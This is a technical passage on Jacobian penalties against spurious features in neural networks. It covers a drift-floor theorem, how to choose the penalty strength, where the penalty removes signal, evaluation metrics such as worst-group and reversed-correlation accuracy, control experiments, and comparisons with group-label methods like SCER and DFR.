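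### The drift floor

In his preprint on the geometric blind spot of ordinary training, Rajput turns this conflict into a theorem. It covers the linear model above, with Gaussian features and some noise in the label. The network minimises squared error and has enough capacity to reach the best predictor, and its head's output moves at most L times as far as its input. Under small noise of variance σ² in every input direction, the drift of the representation is then at least of the order of

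σ²ρ²/L².

The proof has four steps:

1. Under squared error, the best predictor is the average label given the input, which is s + ρn. Its derivative with respect to n is therefore ρ.
2. The input affects the output only through the representation. By the chain rule, ρ is the product of the head's gradient and Ju, where u is the direction of n. The head's gradient has length at most L, so the average length of Ju is at least ρ/L.
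3. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the average of ‖Ju‖² is at least ρ²/L².
4. The squared Frobenius norm includes every direction, so it is at least as large as ‖Ju‖². The drift identity multiplies it by σ².

With ρ = 0.5, L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the floor is 0.0025. The drift identity is only approximate for a curved encoder, so Rajput takes σ small enough for the error to be at most half the floor. The proof therefore guarantees half the stated floor for these encoders.

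The floor doesn't depend on the number of training examples or the size of the network. A penalty can lower the drift further because the penalised network no longer minimises squared error alone. Rescaling could also reduce the drift, because it makes the head more sensitive and so raises L. Rajput checked for this in a vision transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-10. L reached about 1.40 with and without his uniform penalty.

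The same argument applies to the core feature. The best predictor's gradient is (1, ρ), so the encoder's average squared Jacobian norm must be at least (1 + ρ²)/L². At ρ = 0.5 this minimum is 1.25/L², only a fifth of which comes from the spurious feature. If the average falls below 1/L², the encoder and head together cannot respond to s at full strength. A developer who keeps raising λ because the drift keeps falling will eventually suppress the core feature.

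In practice the floor is too loose to serve as a stopping point. In the CIFAR-10 transformer, a comparison using a single estimated nuisance direction gave a 1,758-fold gap. That direction accounted for 1.5% of the total drift, and fifty directions accounted for 26%. Rajput attributes part of the gap to identifiable causes and estimates that a factor of roughly 10 to 100 remains for the penalised network.

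The first version of the preprint said that every deployed supervised model has such a blind spot. The revision proves this only for the linear Gaussian case with direct influence and presents the results on deep networks as observations. It also withdraws a claim about encoders that are equally sensitive in all directions.

### What a changed correlation justifies

The theorem shows that an accurate predictor must respond to n, but whether that response does harm depends on deployment. Suppose the sign of ρ is reversed in a share p of deployment cases. A predictor with weight w on n then has an expected extra error of

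(1 − p)(ρ − w)² + p(ρ + w)².

Removing n entirely adds ρ² to the loss in every case. Keeping it at full weight adds nothing in the unchanged cases and 4ρ² in the reversed ones, for an average of 4pρ². Full removal is therefore better than no penalty only when p exceeds 1/4.

Partial removal is better than either for any p between 0 and 1/2. The expected error is lowest at w = ρ(1 − 2p), and the penalised weight is ρ/(1 + λ), so the best strength is

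λ = 2p/(1 − 2p).

The errors in this table are multiples of ρ²:

| Share reversed, p | Error with no penalty | Error with full removal | Best λ | Error at best λ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | No limit | 1.00 |

When one case in ten is reversed, full removal leads to two and a half times as much error as using no penalty. Validation data with the same correlations as the training data correspond to p = 0, where the formula gives λ = 0, so tuning on such data leads to using no penalty.

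The best λ depends on the amplitude of n but not on ρ. If n has amplitude b, the formula gains a factor of b². At p = 0.1, a feature of amplitude 3 needs λ = 2.25 for the same proportional reduction that λ = 0.25 gives at amplitude 1.

Few developers know p, but a rough guess is often good enough. Choosing λ for a guess p′ when the true share is p adds 4(p′ − p)²ρ² to the lowest possible error, so a guess that is off by 0.1 adds 0.04ρ². A developer who knows only that p is between 0 and 1/2 can use p′ = 1/4 (λ = 1 at amplitude 1), which adds at most 0.25ρ².

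These calculations minimise the average error. If a developer instead wants to minimise the error in the worse of the two groups, the best choice is w = 0 for any p, even if reversed cases are very rare. Any positive weight on n raises the error in the reversed cases above ρ², and any negative weight does so in the unchanged cases. Targeting worst-group accuracy therefore favours stronger penalties than targeting average accuracy does.

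#### The same strength in a uniform penalty

A uniform penalty also shrinks the weight on s, so λ has to be much smaller. With ρ = 0.5 and p = 1/4, the deployment errors (now in full, not as multiples of ρ²) are:

| Penalty | λ | Expected error |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| Targeted, best strength | 1 | 0.19 |
| Uniform, best strength | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Uniform, at the targeted penalty's best strength | 1 | 0.44 |

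The best uniform penalty achieves only a fifth of the targeted penalty's improvement. At λ = 1, the best value for the targeted penalty, the uniform penalty is much worse than no penalty. A strength that works for one choice of S therefore may not work for another. But these figures measure squared error, and equal shrinkage would not change a classifier's decisions.

### Cases where the penalty removed signal

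In two of Rajput's tasks, the penalised input changes mattered to the answer. He applied the uniform penalty by noise matching, which compares representations of clean and noisy inputs.

QM9 is a dataset of small molecules, and the task was to predict their quantum properties. These depend on the arrangement of the atoms in space, so noise in the atoms' positions changes the information that the task needs. Rajput first added noise to the positions and then, after poor results, to the descriptions of atoms and bonds instead. The table gives the mean absolute error on clean molecules:

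| Where training added noise | Noise without the penalty | Noise with the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Atom positions | 61.9 | 45.3 |
| Atom and bond descriptions | 23.7 | 22.0 |

Noise on the positions roughly doubled the penalised network's error. Error rose even more in the network without the penalty, so most of the increase came from training on corrupted positions, and the penalty offset some of it. This may also be why a penalty on positions can look helpful, as in Rajput's separate test on molecules with noisy positions.

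Moving the noise to the descriptions roughly halved the penalised network's error. With the noise there, the penalty lowered the error by about 7%. Rajput says he made the change after seeing the first method fail on the same measures. The result also comes from a single seed, so it needs confirmation on other molecules.

The second task was pose estimation, locating a person's joints in a photograph. Rajput measured the share of joints located within a tight tolerance, with 0% to 40% of the person covered. The average was 43.4% for ordinary training, 35.3% for the penalised network and 7.0% for virtual adversarial training.

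The penalised network's representation was nevertheless more stable. With 30% of the person covered, its drift was 0.060, compared with 0.279 for ordinary training, so the penalty would look successful if judged by drift alone.

Rajput again blames the mismatch between the penalty's noise and covering part of a person. That explains why the penalty didn't help, but not why accuracy on uncovered photographs fell from 42.5% to 39.7%. A likely reason is that locating a joint precisely depends on small local changes in the image, which the penalty discourages the encoder from responding to. The loss grew to 12 points at 40% coverage, so the mismatch probably matters as well.

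A penalty can also have little effect on accuracy. When Rajput fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the penalty reduced drift under synonym paraphrases by 77% and accuracy by only 0.69 points. Replacing a word with a synonym rarely changes the sentiment of a review, so the penalty conflicted little with the task.

#### Anchoring the Jacobian instead of shrinking it

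For some tasks, zero is the wrong target for the Jacobian. For industrial inspection, Bauer and Müller train an autoencoder to repair artificial damage added to pictures of defect-free products. At test time, a large difference between a picture and its repaired copy indicates a defect. The autoencoder has to reproduce undamaged regions exactly, but a penalty that pulls its Jacobian towards zero makes it less responsive to fine detail and tends to blur the copy.

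Their solution is to add the same Gaussian noise to the damaged input and to the clean target. For small noise and a locally linear network, this adds the penalty

σ²‖J − I‖²_F,

where J is the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when a small change in the input produces an equal change in the output. Along normal variation in the data, it therefore supports the reconstruction loss instead of opposing it.

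Sample reconstructions are visibly sharper than those of a model trained without the noise. The comparison omits a model trained with the ordinary zero-centred penalty, so it is not direct evidence that anchoring is better. Bauer and Müller also did not study spurious features.

An encoder's representation usually has a different size from its input, so the identity cannot be the target. A developer could instead add ‖(J − J₀)c‖² to the loss, where c is an estimated core direction and J₀ is the encoder's Jacobian before penalisation. This term keeps the encoder's response along c close to its original value, J₀c. In the linear example, the term is zero at the correct weight of 1, so increasing its strength does not shrink the core feature. If the estimate of c included part of n, the term would also preserve some reliance on n. This extension of Bauer and Müller's idea is untested.

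#### Small eigenvalues at large strengths

Suppression can also come from the small entries of S. A covariance matrix estimated from real displacements has some variance in nearly every direction, including core ones. In the linear model of Rajput's matching theorem, the penalty divides the weight along each direction by 1 + 2λμ, where μ is the eigenvalue of S there. Suppose a spurious direction has μ = 2 and a core direction has μ = 0.05:

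| λ | Spurious weight divided by | Core weight divided by |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 41 | 2 |
| 100 | 401 | 11 |

For this reason, Rajput treats the full estimated covariance as a dangerous baseline. He prefers a projector, which gives the top directions a penalty weight of 1 and all others 0. Core directions outside the projector then keep their full weight in the encoder at any λ. Unlike a weak uniform term, the projector does not protect against omitted directions. But accuracy fell in the gas-sensor test as Landers strengthened the uniform term.

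Errors in the projector also do more harm when λ is large. Rajput's bound on the extra drift from estimated directions is proportional to 2α + 2α², where α = 2λ/(1 + 2λ). This factor is 0.39 at λ = 0.1 and 2.2 at λ = 1, and it approaches 4 as λ grows. A developer who is unsure of the estimated directions should therefore start with a small λ.

### Excessive invariance

Work on adversarial robustness had already shown that a network can be too insensitive to changes in its input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used an invertible network, whose output contains enough information to reconstruct the input exactly. They combined the class scores of one image with the rest of another image's output and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had the class scores of the first. They traced this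 insensitivity partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not require a network to use every feature that bears on the label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same failure in networks trained for robustness. They made small changes to images that changed the class human labellers assigned but not the network's prediction. Some of these changes were within the limits where the prediction was mathematically guaranteed to stay the same, so the guarantee ensured a wrong answer. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this kind of error more common.

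Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, describe three regimes of robustness. A weakly robust model still responds to changes off the data manifold. In the middle regime, which they call Bayes-aligned, the model ignores those changes but responds to differences between real images, as an ideal classifier would. An excessively robust model also stops responding to differences between real images, and its accuracy falls.

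A sweep over λ can pass through all three regimes, but the encoder may still rely on shortcuts in the middle one. Background changes lie partly along directions in which the data vary, and an ideal classifier for the training distribution uses the background whenever it adds information. A uniform penalty may remove background features only in the excessive regime, where it also removes core features.

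#### Sensitivity and the arrangement of parts

More recent evidence links sensitivity to one kind of label signal, the way the parts of an image are combined. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested 26 pretrained encoders on pictures of simple shapes. Given a query picture, the encoder had to pick out the picture with the same shapes in the same positions. The query and the correct answer shared no colours, so the encoder could not match them by colour.

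For each encoder, they estimated the largest singular values s₁, s₂, … of the Jacobian and calculated its effective rank,

(s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

Effective rank measures how evenly an encoder's sensitivity is spread over directions. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 0.1 give 1.07. Across the encoders, effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with task accuracy. Three measures of how evenly the representations were spread had correlations of 0.11 or less.

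The correlation looks less convincing in the individual results. Guessing would score 25%, and 21 of the 26 encoders scored below that, so much of the correlation is among encoders that did worse than chance. The three best encoders, with accuracies of 34% to 45%, were also the only three built on ResNet-50. Architecture alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the effective rank of the same networks before training had no significant correlation with accuracy. A separate test of 13 variants of the vision-language model CLIP on natural images also gave a correlation of 0.69.

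None of these encoders had a Jacobian penalty, and effective rank does not change when the whole Jacobian shrinks by a constant factor. The study therefore doesn't show that a smaller Jacobian harms the representation of arrangement, but it does give a reason to watch effective rank during a sweep. A uniform penalty removes small-amplitude features first, which concentrates sensitivity in fewer directions. Some of the lost directions may carry the arrangement of parts, which is the core feature for a label such as "washer above nut".

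### Sweeping the strength

Rajput tested six noise levels for his uniform penalty on CIFAR-10 and evaluated each network at several levels. When evaluated with noise, each network did best relative to the others at the level it had trained on, but training with too little noise lowered accuracy much more than training with too much. At an evaluation noise of 0.20, the network trained at 0.05 scored 46.1%, 23 points below the one trained at 0.20 (69.1%). At an evaluation noise of 0.05, the network trained at 0.20 scored 78.0%, 1.4 points below the one trained at 0.05 (79.4%).

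He therefore recommends the largest noise level that leaves clean accuracy unchanged. This works for label-preserving noise, and following it would have revealed the problem in the pose task. It fails for a spurious feature with direct influence, because removing that feature has to lower accuracy on data that resemble the training set. In that case, the developer should monitor core-feature accuracy instead.

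One way to measure core-feature accuracy is to give the spurious feature the same value in every test image, for example by placing every bird on the same grey background, so that the background cannot help the classifier distinguish the classes. An unfamiliar background may lower the score for reasons unrelated to the penalty, so the relevant baseline is the score on the same test at λ = 0.

A practical sweep starts with λ = 0 and then raises λ by a factor of about three each time, until the penalty visibly harms the task. Each strength needs several seeds. The developer records core-feature accuracy and worst-group accuracy, together with accuracy on held-out data with the training correlations:

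| Training-like accuracy | Core accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Rises | The spurious feature added little information | Raise λ |
| Falls | Steady | Rises | The network is giving up a useful shortcut | Raise λ |
| Falls | Falls | Rises | The penalised directions overlap with the core feature | Correct S or lower λ |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The penalty is suppressing the label signal | Stop and lower λ |
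| Steady | Steady | Steady | The penalty is too weak, or the network evades it | Check for rescaling |

The sweep should stop when core accuracy falls by more than chance would explain. Testing every network on the same images makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose two networks are tested on the same 1,000 images, and on 60 of them one network is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. With separate test sets of 1,000 images and accuracies near 80%, it would be 1.8 points.

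The safest choice is the smallest strength that passes this check and has a worst-group accuracy close to the best. The validation groups may be too small to distinguish between strengths with similar accuracies. Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 80% on that group has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of ten such scores would be partly due to chance.

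#### Capping the penalty's share of the loss

Early in training, the penalty can be large enough to stop the network from learning the task at all. Rajput prevents this by scaling λ down at any step where the weighted penalty exceeds a fixed multiple, or cap, of the task loss. The penalty's share of the total loss is then at most

cap/(1 + cap).

His cap of 0.30 allows a share of up to 23%. To limit the share to 10%, the cap should be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. He also introduces the penalty gradually over the early part of training.

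Rajput says the cap makes tuning λ unnecessary, because the share was exactly cap/(1 + cap) in every run. His proof assumes that gradient descent raises the penalty whenever it is below the cap. But gradient descent minimises the penalty, so the formula is better treated as an upper limit.

The cap also weakens the penalty as the network fits the training data. If the unweighted penalty is 0.5, a cap of 0.30 allows λ to be 0.6 when the task loss is 1, but only 0.006 when the task loss is 0.01. The penalty could then have little effect on a network that classifies nearly every training image correctly with the help of a shortcut. Using the cap only in the early epochs and then holding λ fixed is probably safer for spurious features.

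The penalty's share of the loss doesn't show how much reliance remains, either. In the linear example with ρ = 0.5 and label noise of variance 0.25, the trained model gives:

| λ | Reliance on n, compared with no penalty | Penalty's share of the loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 91% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 4% |

A small share can mean that the penalty is too weak to matter or that it has already removed most of the feature. Only accuracy on suitable test data can distinguish the two.

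### Choosing the strength without group labels

This procedure doesn't need group labels for the training set, but the sweep needs some evidence about the spurious feature. A small labelled validation set is often the easiest source. A developer who can recognise the background in a photograph can label a few hundred validation images. If the data contains no minority groups, artificial image pairs with swapped backgrounds can replace them.

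When neither is possible, the developer can limit how much accuracy the penalty is allowed to remove. Suppressing the spurious feature should lower accuracy by no more than that feature contributes. To estimate its contribution, the developer trains one network on the original images and another on images with the suspected feature masked or randomised, then compares their accuracies on training-like data. The difference is the limit, and a larger loss suggests that the penalty is suppressing core features too.

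On the original ColorMNIST, the best accuracy on training-like data is 85% with colour and 75% without it, so the acceptable drop in accuracy is 10 points. SITAR scores 71.8%, about three points below the 75% achievable from shape alone. Some of that shortfall may come from its small autoencoder rather than the penalty, so the comparison network should use the same architecture.

The budget is less useful for a feature that masking cannot isolate, such as the style of a text. It is also reliable only if the network trained without the feature had enough data to learn the core feature well. Otherwise, the estimated budget is too large and allows too strong a penalty.

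Another option is to treat the images that an ordinarily trained network misclassifies as a rough minority group, as Just Train Twice does. If that network relies mostly on the background, its validation errors will include many birds on mismatched backgrounds, and rising accuracy on those errors is a sign that the penalty works. The errors also include blurred and mislabelled images, so accuracy can rise for other reasons. The first network scores zero on these images by construction, so any other network will look better. The fair baseline is therefore a second ordinary network trained with a different seed.

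If the developer is unsure whether a shortcut exists, they should also measure how much the penalty lowers accuracy without one, by running the same training on data in which the suspected feature is unrelated to the label. Pal and colleagues found that SITAR lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 68.8% when there was no shortcut. A developer who would not accept a loss of that size to protect against a possible shortcut should choose a smaller λ or leave the penalty out.

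## Testing whether reliance on the spurious feature has fallen

After choosing λ, the developer still has to show that the penalised network relies less on the spurious feature than an unpenalised one. The five common measurements of this, from strongest evidence to weakest, are accuracy with the correlation reversed, worst-group accuracy, the change in predictions when only the spurious feature is edited, sensitivity along the spurious direction relative to a core direction, and the overall Jacobian norm.

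They can disagree completely. Suppose the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The core input s is y plus standard normal noise, and the spurious input n equals y in 90% of training cases and −y in the rest. Two linear predictors classify by the sign of w₁s + w₂n. Predictor A has weights (w₁, w₂) = (3, 1), and predictor B has weights (0.5, 1).

| Measurement | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---:|---:|
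| Accuracy, training correlation | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, reversed correlation | 76.4% | 24.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 74.8% | 15.9% |
| Predictions that flip when n flips | 16.1% | 84.0% |
| Spurious sensitivity relative to core | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Squared Jacobian norm | 10 | 1.25 |

B's squared norm is an eighth of A's, and B does better on data that resemble the training set, but its output depends mostly on the spurious input.

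### Accuracy with the correlation reversed

Let a₊ be the accuracy on examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label, and a₋ the accuracy on the others. If the feature agrees with the label in a fraction q of the test set, the accuracy is

A(q) = q × a₊ + (1 − q) × a₋.

Reversing the correlation from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 therefore lowers accuracy by 0.8(a₊ − a₋), which is 13 points for predictor A and 67 for B. In their simulated test, Holstege and colleagues used q = 0.5, which removes the correlation instead of reversing it and produces half the drop. A developer who can't collect reversed data can measure a₊ and a₋ on the available examples and calculate A(0.1), provided both kinds of example will look the same at deployment.

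A higher reversed score is not always better. On the reversed test set of the original ColorMNIST, a classifier that uses only shape scores 75%, while one that always contradicts the colour scores 90%. A score clearly above 75% means that the network has learned to predict against the colour, which can happen when a penalty pushes the spurious weight past zero. If the network ignores colour, A(0.9) and A(0.1) are equal.

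The test also loses its value if the developer uses it to choose the network. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for their method on ColorMNIST and kept the network that did best on the test set. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) acknowledges that its hyperparameter ranges for all methods came from "peeking at test-domain performance", as in earlier work.

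When *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* repeated the experiment with squared error, using the training data to choose a predictor would have selected one that did notably worse on the test set than a predictor that ignores the image. A developer therefore needs separate reversed data for validation.

### Worst-group accuracy

For label y and spurious value a, worst-group accuracy is

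minimum over all (y, a) of P(prediction = y | label y, spurious value a).

Measuring worst-group accuracy needs no artificial data, but moving the decision threshold can raise it even if the network relies just as much on the spurious feature. Suppose a network's waterbird score averages 1.5 for waterbirds on water, 0.5 for waterbirds on land, −0.5 for landbirds on water and −1.5 for landbirds on land, with standard normal variation around each average. If the network predicts "waterbird" above 0.5, it classifies only half of the waterbirds on land correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 69%, but changing the background still moves the score by 1. Rebalancing the classes in training can shift the threshold in the same way, so the unpenalised baseline needs the same class balance as the penalised network.

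The average accuracy that papers report alongside worst-group accuracy can also mislead. Sagawa and colleagues reported 97.3% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, which cannot be a plain average over the test set. Every test group makes up at least 11% of the images, so the 40% error rate in the worst group would limit a plain average to at most 95.6%. The reported figure must therefore weight the groups differently, probably by their shares of the training set, where mismatched backgrounds are rare.

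### Editing only the spurious feature

If x and x′ differ only in the spurious feature, the flip rate is

F = share of pairs for which the predicted classes of x and x′ differ.

Editing only the spurious feature isolates the cause of a change better than either accuracy test, because the rest of the image stays the same. This test ranks below them because the edited images may not resemble any input the network will receive in use.

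Editing also leaves traces in the image, so the developer should include a neutral edit that replaces one pond with another. If 20% of predictions flip when a forest replaces the pond and 15% flip when another pond replaces it, most of the flips come from the editing or from differences between ponds.

A network that always predicts "landbird" never flips, so a low flip rate alone does not show that reliance has fallen. The developer should also swap the birds and keep the background, which ought to change the prediction. Changes in probability can understate reliance. If an edit lowers a logit from 8 to 4, the probability falls by less than two percentage points, so the change in the logit is worth reporting too.

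### Sensitivity relative to a core direction

Let u be the spurious direction and w a core direction, with amplitudes a_u and a_w. The relative sensitivity is

R = (a_u² × E‖Ju‖²) / (a_w² × E‖Jw‖²).

Rajput fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and measured how far the representation moved when words were replaced with synonyms, and how far it moved under matched edits that were not paraphrases. The usual mistake is to report only the first distance, which is the numerator of the ratio between the two. These measurements are separate from the one behind the 77% reduction in paraphrase drift described earlier.

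| Network | Movement under paraphrase | Ratio to movement under other edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0244 | 0.765 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0375 | 0.681 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 0.0033 | 0.633 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty cut movement under paraphrase by 91%. But judging by the ratios, movement under the other edits also fell by about 91%, from 0.055 to 0.005, so the network mostly became less sensitive to edits in general. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the ratio more than the penalty did, although it increased movement under paraphrase.

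Rajput also defines an index that compares the encoder's total sensitivity with its sensitivity along one direction, E‖J‖²_F / E‖Jw‖², where w is any unit vector. The index is 1 when the encoder responds only along w, and it grows as the response along w shrinks. He writes that adversarial training drives the index towards 1 along the attacked direction, but suppressing the response there would raise it. A developer who uses the index for a spurious direction should therefore look for a rise, and check that it does not occur merely because the encoder has become more sensitive to noise.

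Even a correct relative sensitivity is only a local measurement, so it can miss the flatness problem described earlier.

### A smaller norm is not evidence of less reliance

The overall Jacobian norm is the square root of E‖J‖²_F. It is useful for checking that a uniform penalty had an effect, but it doesn't show which sensitivity fell, and the network can lower it by rescaling its features.

Rajput provides a good example in which the norm gives a different ranking from another measure. He trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five ways and compared the Jacobian norm with a measure of how the classes are arranged in the representation:

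distance ratio = average distance between two images of the same class / average distance between class centres.

A lower ratio means classes are more compact relative to the distance between them. The table also gives the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the last block's representation. Noise levels are standard deviations.

| Training method | Jacobian norm | Distance ratio, clean | Distance ratio, noise 0.2 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise 0.1 |
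|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 2.468 | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Noisy inputs only | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.646 | 78.7% | 73.7% |
| Uniform noise matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.305 | 79.6% | 72.9% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 2.037 | 78.8% | 67.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.892 | 67.3% | 63.8% |

Adversarial training has the smallest norm but the worst distance ratio on clean images. Uniform noise matching has the best ratio, though its norm is nearly three times as large. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because virtual adversarial training has a poor ratio despite good clean accuracy.

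On clean images and at noise 0.05, adversarial training gives a worse distance ratio than ordinary training, but at noise 0.1 and above it gives a better one (1.461 against 1.584 at 0.1).

Rajput explains the result by arguing that adversarial training suppresses sensitivity in the attacked direction but not in others. This is plausible, but he did not measure how sensitivity was distributed among directions in these networks. He instead reports the norm divided by the distance ratio.

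The comparison lacks an explicit Jacobian penalty and two other close alternatives, as Rajput acknowledges. Only the adversarial row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.53 for the norm and 0.020 for the clean distance ratio. The other rows come from one seed. By contrast, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) ran each of its ColorMNIST experiments ten times to estimate the spread.

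#### The distance ratio can reward a shortcut

The experiment did not test a spurious feature, so it shows only that a small norm is not the same as a good class arrangement. The distance ratio could even favour a network that relies on a shortcut. In the example at the start of this section, a representation that stores only the spurious input n has a ratio of 0.23 on the training data, compared with 0.56 for one that stores only the core input s. The spurious input usually agrees with the label and has no other noise, so it produces tighter classes.

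The ratio can also fall when classes become less compact. Rajput fine-tuned an ImageNet vision transformer with his penalty and lowered its ratio from 1.230 to 0.936. Distances within classes rose by 64%, so distances between class centres must have more than doubled. He compared this network with the original pretrained one, not one fine-tuned without the penalty, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for some of the change.

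### What the penalty adds to training on noisy inputs

In uniform noise matching, Rajput trains on the task loss for both clean and noisy images, plus a penalty on the distance between their representations. A comparison with ordinary training therefore measures the combined effect of the noisy examples and the penalty.

The "noisy inputs only" network separates them, because it processes the same clean and noisy images but has no matching term. The table gives the accuracy of the complete CIFAR-10 classifiers:

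| Test images | Ordinary training | Noisy inputs only | Noisy inputs and matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 70.4% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Noise 0.05 | 65.5% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Noise 0.1 | 51.8% | 74.4% | 74.2% |

At noise 0.1, training on noisy images accounts for the whole improvement of more than 22 points. The matching term makes no meaningful difference to accuracy, and Rajput estimates single-seed variation at about 3 points in a related test. But the term improves the distance ratio from 1.074 to 0.904 and lowers the norm from 13.09 to 8.08. Whether those changes help with another task, or with a spurious feature, has not been tested.

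His chest X-ray experiment had the same result. Accuracy under the worst shift is 62.5% with ordinary training and 82.5% with noisy inputs, with or without the matching term. Average accuracy over the shifts is 89.8% without the term and 89.9% with it.

The X-ray figures also show how much results can depend on the set-up. Virtual adversarial training reaches 73.1% here, about nine points below noise matching, but in *The Matching Principle* it clearly beat the uniform penalty on what seems to be the same task.

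### Controls for a fair test

A developer who wants to credit an improvement to a targeted Jacobian penalty needs at least four controls besides ordinary training. Each should have the same architecture, tuning budget and number of seeds.

| Control | What it means if the control does equally well |
|---|---|
| Noise or edited inputs, with no penalty | The extra training data caused the gain |
| Uniform penalty of its own best strength | General smoothing was enough |
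| Penalty on wrong directions | The choice of directions did not matter |
| Method that uses group labels | Group labels could achieve the same result without a Jacobian penalty |

For a penalty on paired images, the first control trains on the edited images with their correct labels but does not penalise the distance between representations. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) includes a similar comparison. Its full method generates variants of Waterbirds photographs with random backgrounds, trains an encoder to give the variants similar representations (the invariance stage), and then trains a classifier. The full method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy, while training directly on the variants without the invariance stage reached 89.6%. The invariance stage added 2.9 points, and the new images, together with a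 training method that uses group labels, accounted for the rest.

The wrong-direction control should penalise the same number of directions as the targeted penalty, with the same total weight. This control is worth the extra runs because penalising the wrong directions recovered most of the gain in the Fashion-MNIST test with known directions. For a linear head, whitening is a useful fifth control because it doesn't require group labels.

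### Comparing with methods that use group labels

Group labels, which record each example's class and spurious feature, let a developer regularise the representation without computing derivatives. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SCER, a method that estimates two directions from the average representation of each group. The spurious direction comes from differences between backgrounds within a class, and the core direction from differences between classes on the same background. The loss penalises head weights aligned with the spurious direction and rewards alignment with the core direction. SCER adds these terms to the loss of GroupDRO (Sagawa and colleagues), which gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

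Park and colleagues motivate this with a formula for worst-group error. For a single weight vector β, their expression simplifies to

error = Φ(½(g_spurious − g_core)), with g = βᵀΔ / √(βᵀΣβ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the spurious or core direction before scaling, and Σ is the covariance of the representation. Each g measures how far the class score moves, in standard deviations of the score. Dividing the whole representation by ten changes neither g, so the formula gives no credit for a smaller norm.

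If g_spurious = 1 and g_core = 3, the error is 15.9%. Removing only the spurious part lowers it to 6.7%. But if the regulariser also halves the core part, the error rises to 22.7%, even though the head no longer relies on the spurious feature.

As published, the method takes the absolute value of each component when computing the directions. If a change of background raises one feature and lowers another equally, the true direction is (1, −1), but the method gives (1, 1), which is perpendicular to it. A developer using these group differences in a Jacobian penalty should keep the signs.

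#### Worst-group results

The table gives worst-group accuracy from Park and colleagues. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the background is spuriously correlated with the animal. LISA blends examples from different groups, PDE expands the training set gradually, and ElRep penalises the norm of the final representation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ColorMNIST |
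|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 46.5% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

SCER is best or tied for best on all four datasets. GroupDRO is its natural control, since the two differ mainly in the regulariser. The regulariser seems to add 12.6 points on Waterbirds but at most 2.4 on the other datasets. ElRep is the closest method in the table to a uniform penalty, although it restricts the size of the representation, not its derivatives. It does well on the first two datasets but is ten points worse than ordinary training on MetaShift.

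SCER's large gain on Waterbirds is doubtful because the GroupDRO result comes from another paper. *SAGE* (2026) reports 89.9% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds, which would reduce SCER's advantage to 1.3 points. It also reports 92.9% for DFR, which retrains only the linear head on data with group labels. An encoder trained in the ordinary way can therefore contain enough information about the bird to do well in every Waterbirds group, so a penalty on the encoder should have to beat retraining the head. On CelebA, DFR reaches 88.3%, which is below SCER.

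The MetaShift results in the two papers clearly come from different set-ups, since DFR scores 72.8% in *SAGE*, ten points below ordinary training in the table above. Rerunning the baselines is therefore much safer than copying their scores. SITAR's Waterbirds result can't be compared with any of these because its training data contained no minority groups.

#### Where the group labels enter

A method can train without group labels and still depend on them to choose its settings. *SAGE* lists Just Train Twice at 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when the validation set has group labels, and 40.6% when it does not.

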